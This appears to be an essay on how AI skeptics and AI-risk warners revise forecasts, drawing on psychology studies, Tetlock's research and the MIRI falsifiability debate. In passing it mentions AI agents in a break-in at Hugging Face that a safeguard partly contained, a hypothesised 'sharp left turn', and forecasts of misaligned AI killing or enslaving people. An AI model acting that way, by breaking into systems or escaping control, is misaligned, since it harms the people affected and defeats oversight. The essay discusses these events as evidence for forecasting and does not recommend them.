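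The researchers also tested other explanations. Reading about any nonhuman thing in humanlike terms might make people think about what is special about humans, or participants might guess what the researchers hoped to find and answer accordingly. The effect persisted in these tests. In another experiment, the researchers only mentioned that AI was improving, and the ratings still went up.

A reliable effect in a study this large may still be small. With 400 people in each group, researchers have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. If the true difference were that small, a randomly chosen person who had read about AI would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who had read about trees only about 56% of the time.

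Santoro and Monin predicted that people who read about AI would downgrade the attributes humans share with it, but participants considered logic and language just as essential as before. Skeptics are usually accused of no longer counting an ability once a machine has it. These participants kept the old abilities and gave more weight to others, which is more like adding a requirement than withdrawing one. People can still postpone a conclusion forever by adding requirements, but they aren't denying that the earlier ones mattered.

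Rating love as essential to being human is also not a view about intelligence, since a person can consistently think that love matters more to humanity than logic does and that a loveless machine is brilliant. None of the participants had named a milestone beforehand. The researchers compared two groups, which is a good way to find out what the article caused but can't show that any particular person went back on an earlier standard.

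The data are also old by AI standards. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin say that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. They ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by them. Monin told Simmons that the effect was probably growing, but people could equally have gotten used to AI.

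Researchers could repeat the survey of 200 people at little expense. Respondents might now move humor and personality to the shared list, because language models tell jokes and keep up a recognizable personality. If respondents also rated those two attributes as less essential than participants did before ChatGPT, that would be some evidence of the downgrading that Santoro and Monin looked for and did not find.

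### Judging art after AI

*Moving the Goal Posts*, a follow-up, comes closer to how people actually use standards by examining how they judge human-made art after seeing art made by AI. On Reddit's art forums and in Artnet reviews, people treated criteria that don't apply to AI as more important after ChatGPT came out than before. Much else changed in the art world over the same period, so that comparison is weak on its own. In the paper's preregistered experiment, participants who first evaluated an AI-made sculpture placed more importance on criteria less applicable to AI when they then judged a human's work.

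This is a real change of criteria, but it may be a reasonable one. If machines can produce a polished image in seconds, buyers can infer less about an artist's effort from polish, and collectors may value other qualities more because they have become relatively rare. What people value can sensibly depend on what machines can do, but whether a task requires intelligence can't depend on it in the same way. People may still learn something about the task when a machine succeeds at it.

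People also react to the mere belief that AI made something. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which researchers showed everyone the same three slogans and changed only whether they credited a human or an AI. Participants found the task less meaningful when they thought AI had written the slogans. This isn't goalpost shifting, because they were judging the task and not the slogans' quality. But researchers could test for goalpost shifting with this method, by giving skeptics the same mathematical argument under a human's name and under a model's and asking how much understanding it displays.

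### Standards that drift without a motive

Everyone in the studies of hiring and AI had a possible reason to prefer one conclusion, but Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that standards can shift even without such a reason. They showed students hundreds of dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end. The researchers then cut that share to 6% for some participants, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who kept seeing the original mixture did not change their judgments.

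Seven studies, all with Harvard students, varied the procedure:

| Study | Participants | What the researchers did | What happened to the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Made blue dots rarer | It widened |
| 2 | 39 | Told people that blue dots would become rarer | It widened |
| 3 | 91 | Asked some people to stay consistent, and offered some of these a bonus | It widened |
| 4 | 37 | Made blue dots rarer suddenly for some people | It widened |
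| 5 | 22 | Made blue dots more common | It narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | Made threatening faces rarer | It widened |
| 7 | 84 | Made unethical research proposals rarer | It widened |

The drift mostly affected borderline cases. In the study of research proposals, participants rejected more of the ambiguous proposals when clearly unethical ones became rare. One ambiguous proposal involved giving people a plant as a remedy for itching, though it would make them itch. Asking people to be consistent didn't reduce the drift, and offering $10 to the five most consistent participants reduced it by only about 30% on the researchers' statistical measure.

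Something similar could happen to people who look for flaws in AI. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 answers from a model and finds 100 serious mistakes and 200 trivial ones, but counts only the serious ones as errors. A later model makes 20 serious mistakes and 80 trivial ones in 1,000 answers. If the reviewer now counts both kinds, the reported error rate is 10% both times, and the reviewer will honestly report no improvement.

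A simple check for this is to shuffle the old answers in with the new ones, remove the labels and ask the reviewer to grade them all again. If the reviewer now rejects old answers they once accepted, their standard has drifted.

The comparison does not fit every critic. Levari's participants judged whatever appeared on the screen, while Marcus searched for questions that the current model got wrong. Someone who searches until they find 15 failures will end up with 15 whether or not their idea of a failure has changed. Readers would need to know how long the search took to learn about progress from it.

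Changing a standard can also be reasonable. Levari and colleagues contrast a shopper, who should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, with a police officer, who should not start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. A company choosing between two models is like the shopper, since it can reasonably complain about small faults once neither model has large ones. A critic who says that AI still makes the errors it made in 2020 is more like the police officer, because that claim needs a fixed definition of an error.

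The study in which blue dots became more common may fit AI milestones better than the others. As participants saw more blue dots, they became stricter about what counted as blue. People may likewise become stricter about what counts as impressive as machines do more impressive things, without any wish to belittle machines. The same effect could explain Alexander's observation that danger signs look boring once real systems display them. If so, people who are relaxed about a break-in in 2026 may have seen too many smaller incidents to notice how serious it is. This is speculation based on a study of 22 students judging dots, but researchers could test it by showing people descriptions of AI incidents and varying how many are serious.

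Feedback may determine which way a person errs. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tried to reconcile the drift with a large body of earlier research in which people missed more targets when the targets were rare. They found that giving participants feedback on their answers mattered a great deal. Drift is therefore more plausible when someone judges whether an essay shows "real understanding" than when they check a model's arithmetic, where they can find out whether they were right to call an answer wrong. People may also overlook flaws that have become rare, and then they would think AI was better than it is.

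It is still unclear how general the drift is. Five of the seven studies used colored dots. Albrecht and Spektor (2025) ask whether the drift is universal or depends on context in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*. A researcher who wants to repeat the 2018 experiments has been looking for collaborators, according to FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*.

People can also misjudge AI without having a motive to do so or changing their standards. Observers usually expect a person who fails an easy task to fail harder ones, and a person who succeeds at a hard task to manage easier ones. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) formalizes this reasoning and describes an experiment on it with mathematics problems, in which participants had a financial incentive to report their beliefs accurately. The reasoning works for people because most of us tend to find the same things hard. It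 can mislead observers of AI, whose strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern. Skeptics who apply it will read too much into failures on easy tasks, such as miscounting vowels, and promoters will read too much into successes on hard ones, such as winning a mathematics medal.

### Imagining the opposite result

Telling people to be fair may not be a very good remedy for bias. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared it with asking people to think about the opposite possibility. In one experiment, people with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. The researchers told some of them to be as unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had supported the other side. The other experiment was about how people test their first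 impressions of someone's personality, which they tend to do by looking for confirmation.

In both experiments, which had 150 participants in total, asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair did. Considering the opposite also worked when Lord and colleagues gave no explicit instruction but used materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. One likely reason is that people who already think they are fair don't know what to do differently when told to be fair, whereas imagining another result gives them a specific task.

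The instruction is nearly the same as asking whether a critic would have raised the same flaw if the machine had failed. A skeptic who calls a test too short after a model passes it can ask whether they would have called a failure meaningless. Someone who warns about AI's dangers and dismisses a reassuring safety test as artificial can ask whether they would have dismissed an alarming result from the same test. A promoter who blames a low score on the software around a model can ask whether they would have raised the same objection to a high score.

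The answers do not have to be identical. People can reasonably look harder at a result that conflicts with good evidence. If a calculator gives 54 for 7 times 8, the user should suspect it, even though they would have accepted 56 without checking. Some flaws also matter for only one result. For example, leaked answers can explain why a model passed, but they make a failure look even worse. The exercise is most useful for flaws that should count equally whether the model passes or fails, such as a small sample or careless judges.

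### Experts whose forecasts failed

Most of these participants had little at stake. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock studied people with more at stake, following 284 professional commentators and advisers for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For some forecasts, he asked them in advance how likely various outcomes would be if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Tetlock used these numbers, which hardly anyone provides for an AI milestone, to calculate how much each expert's confidence in their view should change afterward. Experts whose forecasts had failed changed their confidence much less than their own numbers required.

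He also asked them to explain themselves. Several defenses came up repeatedly:

- The event almost happened, so the forecast was nearly right.
- The forecast was right except for the timing.
- Something that nobody could have foreseen got in the way.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite mistake would have been worse.

Experts on opposite sides used such defenses. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that American liberals had feared Ronald Reagan would push the Soviet Union back toward Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither group foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but afterward nearly everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for example, said American pressure had driven the Soviets to transform.

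People can use all of these defenses in arguments about AI, and each is sometimes true. Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion was wrong mainly about the timing. The same defense is much weaker for Musk's guess that AI would surpass any single human by around the end of 2025, because the date was most of his claim. People who say that a catastrophe they warned of is merely late should give a new date or explain what would persuade them that it isn't coming.

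People who say their prediction was nearly right need evidence of how close it came. After the break-in at Hugging Face, someone who had warned about AI might say that the agents could easily have done far more damage, and could support this by pointing to a safeguard that happened to hold. A skeptic who had ruled out an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis might say that Claude would have failed without Alpöge. That could be true too, but someone would have to test how far a model gets alone.

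People who warn of danger can most easily claim to have made the right mistake, since a false alarm does less harm than extinction. This argument is a good reason to take precautions against an unlikely disaster, but not to leave one's estimate of its probability unchanged after a forecast fails. Skeptics of the danger can misuse the argument in the same way, by pointing out that excessive caution would have delayed useful medicine.

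One test of these defenses is whether people also use them against themselves. Experts whose forecasts came true rarely told Tetlock that they had nearly been wrong. Both AI systems that won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Anyone who dismisses Christiano's "nearly right" defense should also admit that the forecasters who expected a gold were nearly wrong.

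### Biased people and correct revisions

The experiments make it plausible that some people bend their standards for AI, but they cannot show how many do. The participants were mostly students or members of the public, and people who have published opinions about AI may behave differently. They know more, which could make them better both at noticing real flaws in a test and at inventing excuses. Tetlock's experts are a closer match, but they were forecasting politics. Participants in the studies that did involve AI answered questions about humanity and art, but not about what would count as intelligence.

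Bias also doesn't make a revision wrong. Someone who hated the idea of a thinking machine could have studied Deep Blue's design looking for any reason to revise the standard, and would have found a good one. Motives affect where people look. A motivated skeptic may find every weakness in a test that a machine has passed and never examine the tests it failed, so each complaint can be correct while the overall picture is too pessimistic. Someone with the opposite motive should examine the tests the skeptic ignored.

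A better experiment would recruit people with recorded views on AI and ask how sure they are that a system lacks general intelligence and that a task requires it. The researchers would tell half of them that the system had passed the task and half that it had failed, then ask both questions again. Becoming less sure after a pass that the task requires general intelligence would not prove bias. By Strevens's formula, a person who began 90% sure of each claim and treated the two as independent should end up only about 47% sure of each. If many participants stopped believing that the task requires general intelligence but stayed 90% sure that the system lacks it, the experiment would show that they had shifted the goalposts.

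## Why skeptics and warners revise differently

Even if nobody were biased, skeptics would have to retract more than warners, because the two groups tend to make different kinds of claims. A single success refutes the claim that AI cannot do a certain task, but no number of years without a catastrophe can refute the claim that AI will eventually cause one.

A claim that AI cannot do something can also never be finally confirmed, because a machine that fails today may succeed later, whereas a single catastrophe would prove a claim that AI will eventually cause one. So skeptics' mistakes make headlines, while newspapers don't report that a predicted catastrophe has still not happened. When Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, people could look up what Marcus had said about that goal in 2024. Counting each side's public mistakes is therefore a poor way to judge who reasons better.

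How people revise a claim depends more on its wording than on whether they are skeptics or warners. A reader of Todd's *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* noticed that Marcus's Twitter profile included the line "Warned everyone in 2022 that scaling would run out". Scaling means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. The reader agreed that scaling would run out at some point, but thought it clearly had not yet. Because Marcus's claim has no date, it is as hard to disprove as a warner's undated prediction. Warners also claim that some things cannot be done. MIRI, for example, doubted that anyone could write out an operator's full intentions for a machine, and GPT-4 gave critics a reason to question that doubt.

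### How much waiting should count

Years without a catastrophe count against a warning that has a date. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within 20 years, spread evenly at 2.5 percentage points a year. Five years without one rule out 12.5 points, which leaves 37.5 for a catastrophe in the remaining 15 years and the original 50 for no catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe in those 15 years is then 37.5 / 87.5, or about 43%. The table compares this with the same 50% spread over a century.

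| Quiet years so far | 50% spread over 20 years | 50% spread over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 43% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 47% |
| 15 | 20% | 46% |
| 20 | 0% | 44% |

If no catastrophe happens in the first five years, the chance of one in the next year rises from 2.5% to 2.9% (2.5 / 87.5). A warner can therefore be more worried about next year and less worried overall without contradiction. But they can't predict "50% within 20 years" again from that point unless they have learned something alarming enough to offset five years without a catastrophe, and they should say what it was.

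Warners who never gave a date don't have to change anything they have said. Nobody can spread a 50% chance of catastrophe evenly over an endless future, so even a warner who names no date must think it more likely in some periods than in others. But unless they say which periods, nobody else can work out how far their confidence should have fallen.

Spreading the risk evenly is also a simplification. Many warners expect danger only once AI reaches a certain level of ability, so quiet years before that point don't count against them. This is reasonable if they name the level in advance. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, has done so. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports the group's November forecast that, on the current path, an AI able to match an AI company's own researchers will arrive in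 2027. If 2027 ends without one, the forecast will have been wrong, and people will know that long before they can settle whether AI leads to catastrophe.

Wennerberg also quotes two warnings with time frames. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year, misaligned AI will have stopped people from living normally, whether through death, enslavement or related damage such as a major war. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade.

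These probabilities are so low that a quiet period is only weak evidence against them. Suppose an observer is evenly split between Shlegeris's 20% and a danger skeptic's 0.1%. After a quiet year, the observer should still give Shlegeris's view about 44%. If Hubinger meant exactly 10%, a quiet decade would lower an evenly split observer's confidence in his view only to about 47%, because he also thought a quiet decade was by far the most likely result. Repeated forecasts are easier to test. If Shlegeris said 20% every year and five years passed quietly, the observer's confidence in his view should fall to about 25%.

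### Barnett and Kokotajlo on falsifiability

Barnett and colleagues called MIRI's theory unfalsifiable in their 2025 essay. Barnett had already argued about that word with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, in the comments under the LessWrong post *MIRI 2024 communications strategy*.

Barnett wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%. He complained that they rarely made new predictions about what would happen beforehand. Yudkowsky answered that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them, and Barnett called this answer a "cop-out".

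Some commenters defended Yudkowsky's answer. One pointed out that anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human, even though nobody can predict its moves. Barnett thought this comparison left too much unstated, such as why AI and humanity would be playing a game that only one of them could win. Another commenter argued that scientists who forecast the climate in 2100 almost always have forecasts for 2040 and 2070 as well. The climate comparison seems better, because a person who understands why a process ends in disaster should usually be able to say at least a little about the middle of it.

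Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett would make the same complaint about him. Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. After the two talked in person, Kokotajlo posted his own conclusion that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. He argued that calling theory X unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that X and some rival Y make the same predictions, so Y must be equally unfalsifiable. If "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will not kill everyone" lead people to expect the same events until it is too late, a critic can't hold the lack of early predictions against only one of them. Kokotajlo thought the critic should instead admit to preferring Y for other reasons and to expecting no evidence that would change this preference.

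Another commenter preferred the usual definition, under which a theory is falsifiable if some observation could contradict it. "Jesus will come again" and "Jesus will not come again" are rivals, but only the second could turn out to be false tomorrow. Kokotajlo answered that anyone who believes the first must give some probability to it happening tomorrow, so each day without a second coming is slight evidence against that belief.

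The commenter was right about the ordinary meaning of the word, but Kokotajlo's answer is more useful because it applies the waiting calculation again. His answer also limits his defense of MIRI. If each day without disaster is slight evidence against doom, the two theories make slightly different predictions, and a warner who expects doom soon should lose confidence faster than one who expects it late.

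His argument works best against danger skeptics who think the burden of proof is entirely on the other side. The belief that there will be no catastrophe also predicts very little about the next few years. Someone who holds it because past technologies turned out well is relying on a starting assumption. That assumption may be a good one, but no evidence about current AI has confirmed it.

The argument is less help to someone who is more than 80% sure of doom. If both theories fit everything seen so far, observation can't have raised anyone's confidence to 80%, so that confidence would have to come from theoretical arguments alone. One commenter noted that MIRI seemed to have grown more confident over the years. By conservation of expected evidence, if observations caused that, different observations would have made MIRI less confident, so its theory was testable all along. Another replied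 that mathematicians learn things without observing anything. That is true, but MIRI's critics can then reasonably ask which new argument raised its confidence.

### What each side keeps

A plausible hypothesis is that skeptics and warners both keep their conclusions, but skeptics replace the test while warners change the date or the mechanism. The logic of their claims would encourage this. After a machine passes the test, a skeptic can still say that it isn't intelligent, and after the predicted date passes without disaster, a warner can still say that disaster is coming.

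Marcus, with his successive lists of problems, fits the skeptics' half. Alexander's *My Bet* quotes his original verdict that GPT-2 was "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis, and so far it has failed". (The hypothesis is that minds acquire their knowledge from experience.)

The clearest example of how warners revise comes from outside AI. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, and in 1971 he said he would "take even money" that England would not exist in 2000. He later admitted that he would have lost the bet, but added that the English were "having all kinds of problems". In 2015 he said that if he were writing the book again, his language would be "even more apocalyptic". In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) likens today's AI warnings to Ehrlich's book and to the computer models of the 1970s that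 predicted environmental collapse. The comparison is a good reason to ask warners for dates and record them, but it can't show that they are wrong about AI, which is a separate danger with its own evidence.

*Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, in which the programmer Dan Luu tells Ehrlich's story, is mainly about a skeptic who does not fit the hypothesis. Ed Zitron, a popular critic of the technology industry, changes the date of his predictions. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company" that was turning to AI out of desperation, but its revenue then grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. In December 2024 he said generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 he said the models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu compares him to the futurist and promoter Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2001 that people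 would have unlimited lifespans by 2011. Although Zitron keeps announcing the end of progress and Kurzweil its triumph, both can replace a failed forecast with a similar one for a later date.

Others changed the conclusion itself, as Hofstadter and Litt did when AI exceeded their expectations. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) accepts the direction in which believers in superintelligence think AI is heading, but treats its speed and scale as separate questions. This is a real concession, and events could still prove his claims about speed wrong.

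Snider (2026), who shares some of the warners' views, accepts in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that very powerful AI is close but argues that the proof should not make anyone think doom is more likely. Some warners had predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behavior does not. Snider says this did not happen. He also thinks people were lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently in the wider world. Warners can reply that the turn may still come with stronger systems, but they should then say how strong. By 2024, Kokotajlo had already changed his view of the mechanism and part of his conclusion. He said then that he did not find the idea of a sharp left turn particularly useful, and he put the chance of literal extinction below 50%, though he still put the chance of something comparably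 bad above 50%.

Snider also links to an earlier post and says that Yudkowsky named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis there as a dangerous threshold. If so, Yudkowsky did not choose this milestone after the fact, but one post can't show that it was the warning sign people named most often.

Nobody appears to have coded such revisions systematically. The existing collections record whether predictions came true:

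- davegoldblatt, in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts. Claude and ChatGPT scored them against the evidence as of March 2026.
- AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled 5 of its 12 forecasts by August. Only the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four had also predicted rapid progress, including one that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
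- The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists forecasts such as the mathematician I. J. Good's, from 1965, that an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably exist by 2000. It labels every entry either falsified or open, so it has no place for a forecast that came true.

If the scores for Marcus are roughly right, he was right more often than not, even though he is best known for a few failed tests. His case would then show that a skeptic's embarrassments can be a misleading guide to his overall record. But AI systems did the scoring, and a claim that a current model makes a certain mistake is much easier to get right than a forecast.

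To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to take a fair sample of people and record each person's conclusion, test, date and mechanism before and after an event. The people coding the statements should not know which camp each one came from, though they could often guess. Until someone does this, the hypothesis rests on a handful of famous people, several of whom do not fit it.

### The costs of being wrong

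A missed warning about extinction would be far worse than a false alarm, so people can have good reason to act on a danger they consider unlikely. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives the example of Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist. Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety, and founded an institute for mathematicians who want to help. If they could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save, on average, 0.1% of the world's population, or more than eight million lives.

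Gowers joined the institute's advisory panel although he was less worried about AI than Tsimerman was. Until recently he had been more anxious about climate change, and he said he did not really know how worried he ought to be about AI. He joined because of what was at stake, without treating the stakes as evidence that the danger was likely.

A pause in AI development could also do harm. In his exchange with MIRI's defenders, Barnett argued that advanced AI would probably save a great many lives and that a pause would barely reduce the risk. On those assumptions, he could oppose a pause without thinking the risk was close to zero. Someone asked him whether most people would accept a 20% chance of dying within five years in return for an 80% chance of a longer life and much better technology. People who agreed on every probability could still answer differently.

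False alarms also reduce trust. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) complains that technology companies have for years announced imminent dangers to make their products sound powerful, and that the public no longer knows what to believe. He includes Hubinger's estimate among these warnings and, after describing several older ones, says that "None of that has come to pass". Hubinger's forecast covered ten years, and only a month had passed. But Jones has a point about listeners, who often hear a warning of a 10% chance as a prediction that the event will happen.

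If someone raises ten separate alarms, each with a 5% chance of being right, there is a 60% chance that all ten will be false (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Raising them may still be worthwhile if the danger is great enough. But listeners can judge the warner's record fairly only if the warner said 5% each time, and a warner who sounded certain can't cite the low odds to excuse the false alarms.

### When nobody would be left to keep score

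In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that this would not happen by 2030. Nobody will ever be able to observe that his forecast was wrong, because it would be wrong only if all humans were dead.

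A well-known thought experiment suggests that survival can be evidence against a risk of extinction, although some people conclude that it never can. A prisoner faces a firing squad, and every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, a warner who gave a 12.5% chance of extinction in the first five years, and then lived through them, should become less confident.

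Survivors can still read too much into a skeptic's perfect record. Suppose the risk of extinction was 20% in each of five periods. Humanity would have about a 33% chance of surviving all five, and if it did, a skeptic who predicted survival each time would have a perfect record. That record is about three times as likely if there was never any risk, so it is moderate evidence of safety but far from proof.

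Most disasters short of extinction would leave witnesses. Shlegeris's 20% estimate includes wars and the release of biological weapons, so people could hold him to much of it, as they would with any other forecast. Warners who expect smaller disasters before the final one can predict how many there will be, how serious they will be and when they will happen by.

Bets on extinction have a similar problem, since a warner who wins can't collect. The bettors can solve it by having the skeptic pay first. For example, the skeptic gives the warner $100 today, and the warner owes $200 in 2030 if people are still around. Ignoring interest, a warner should accept only if they think the chance of extinction by then is at least 50%. A warner who thinks it is 10% should refuse to owe more than about $111.
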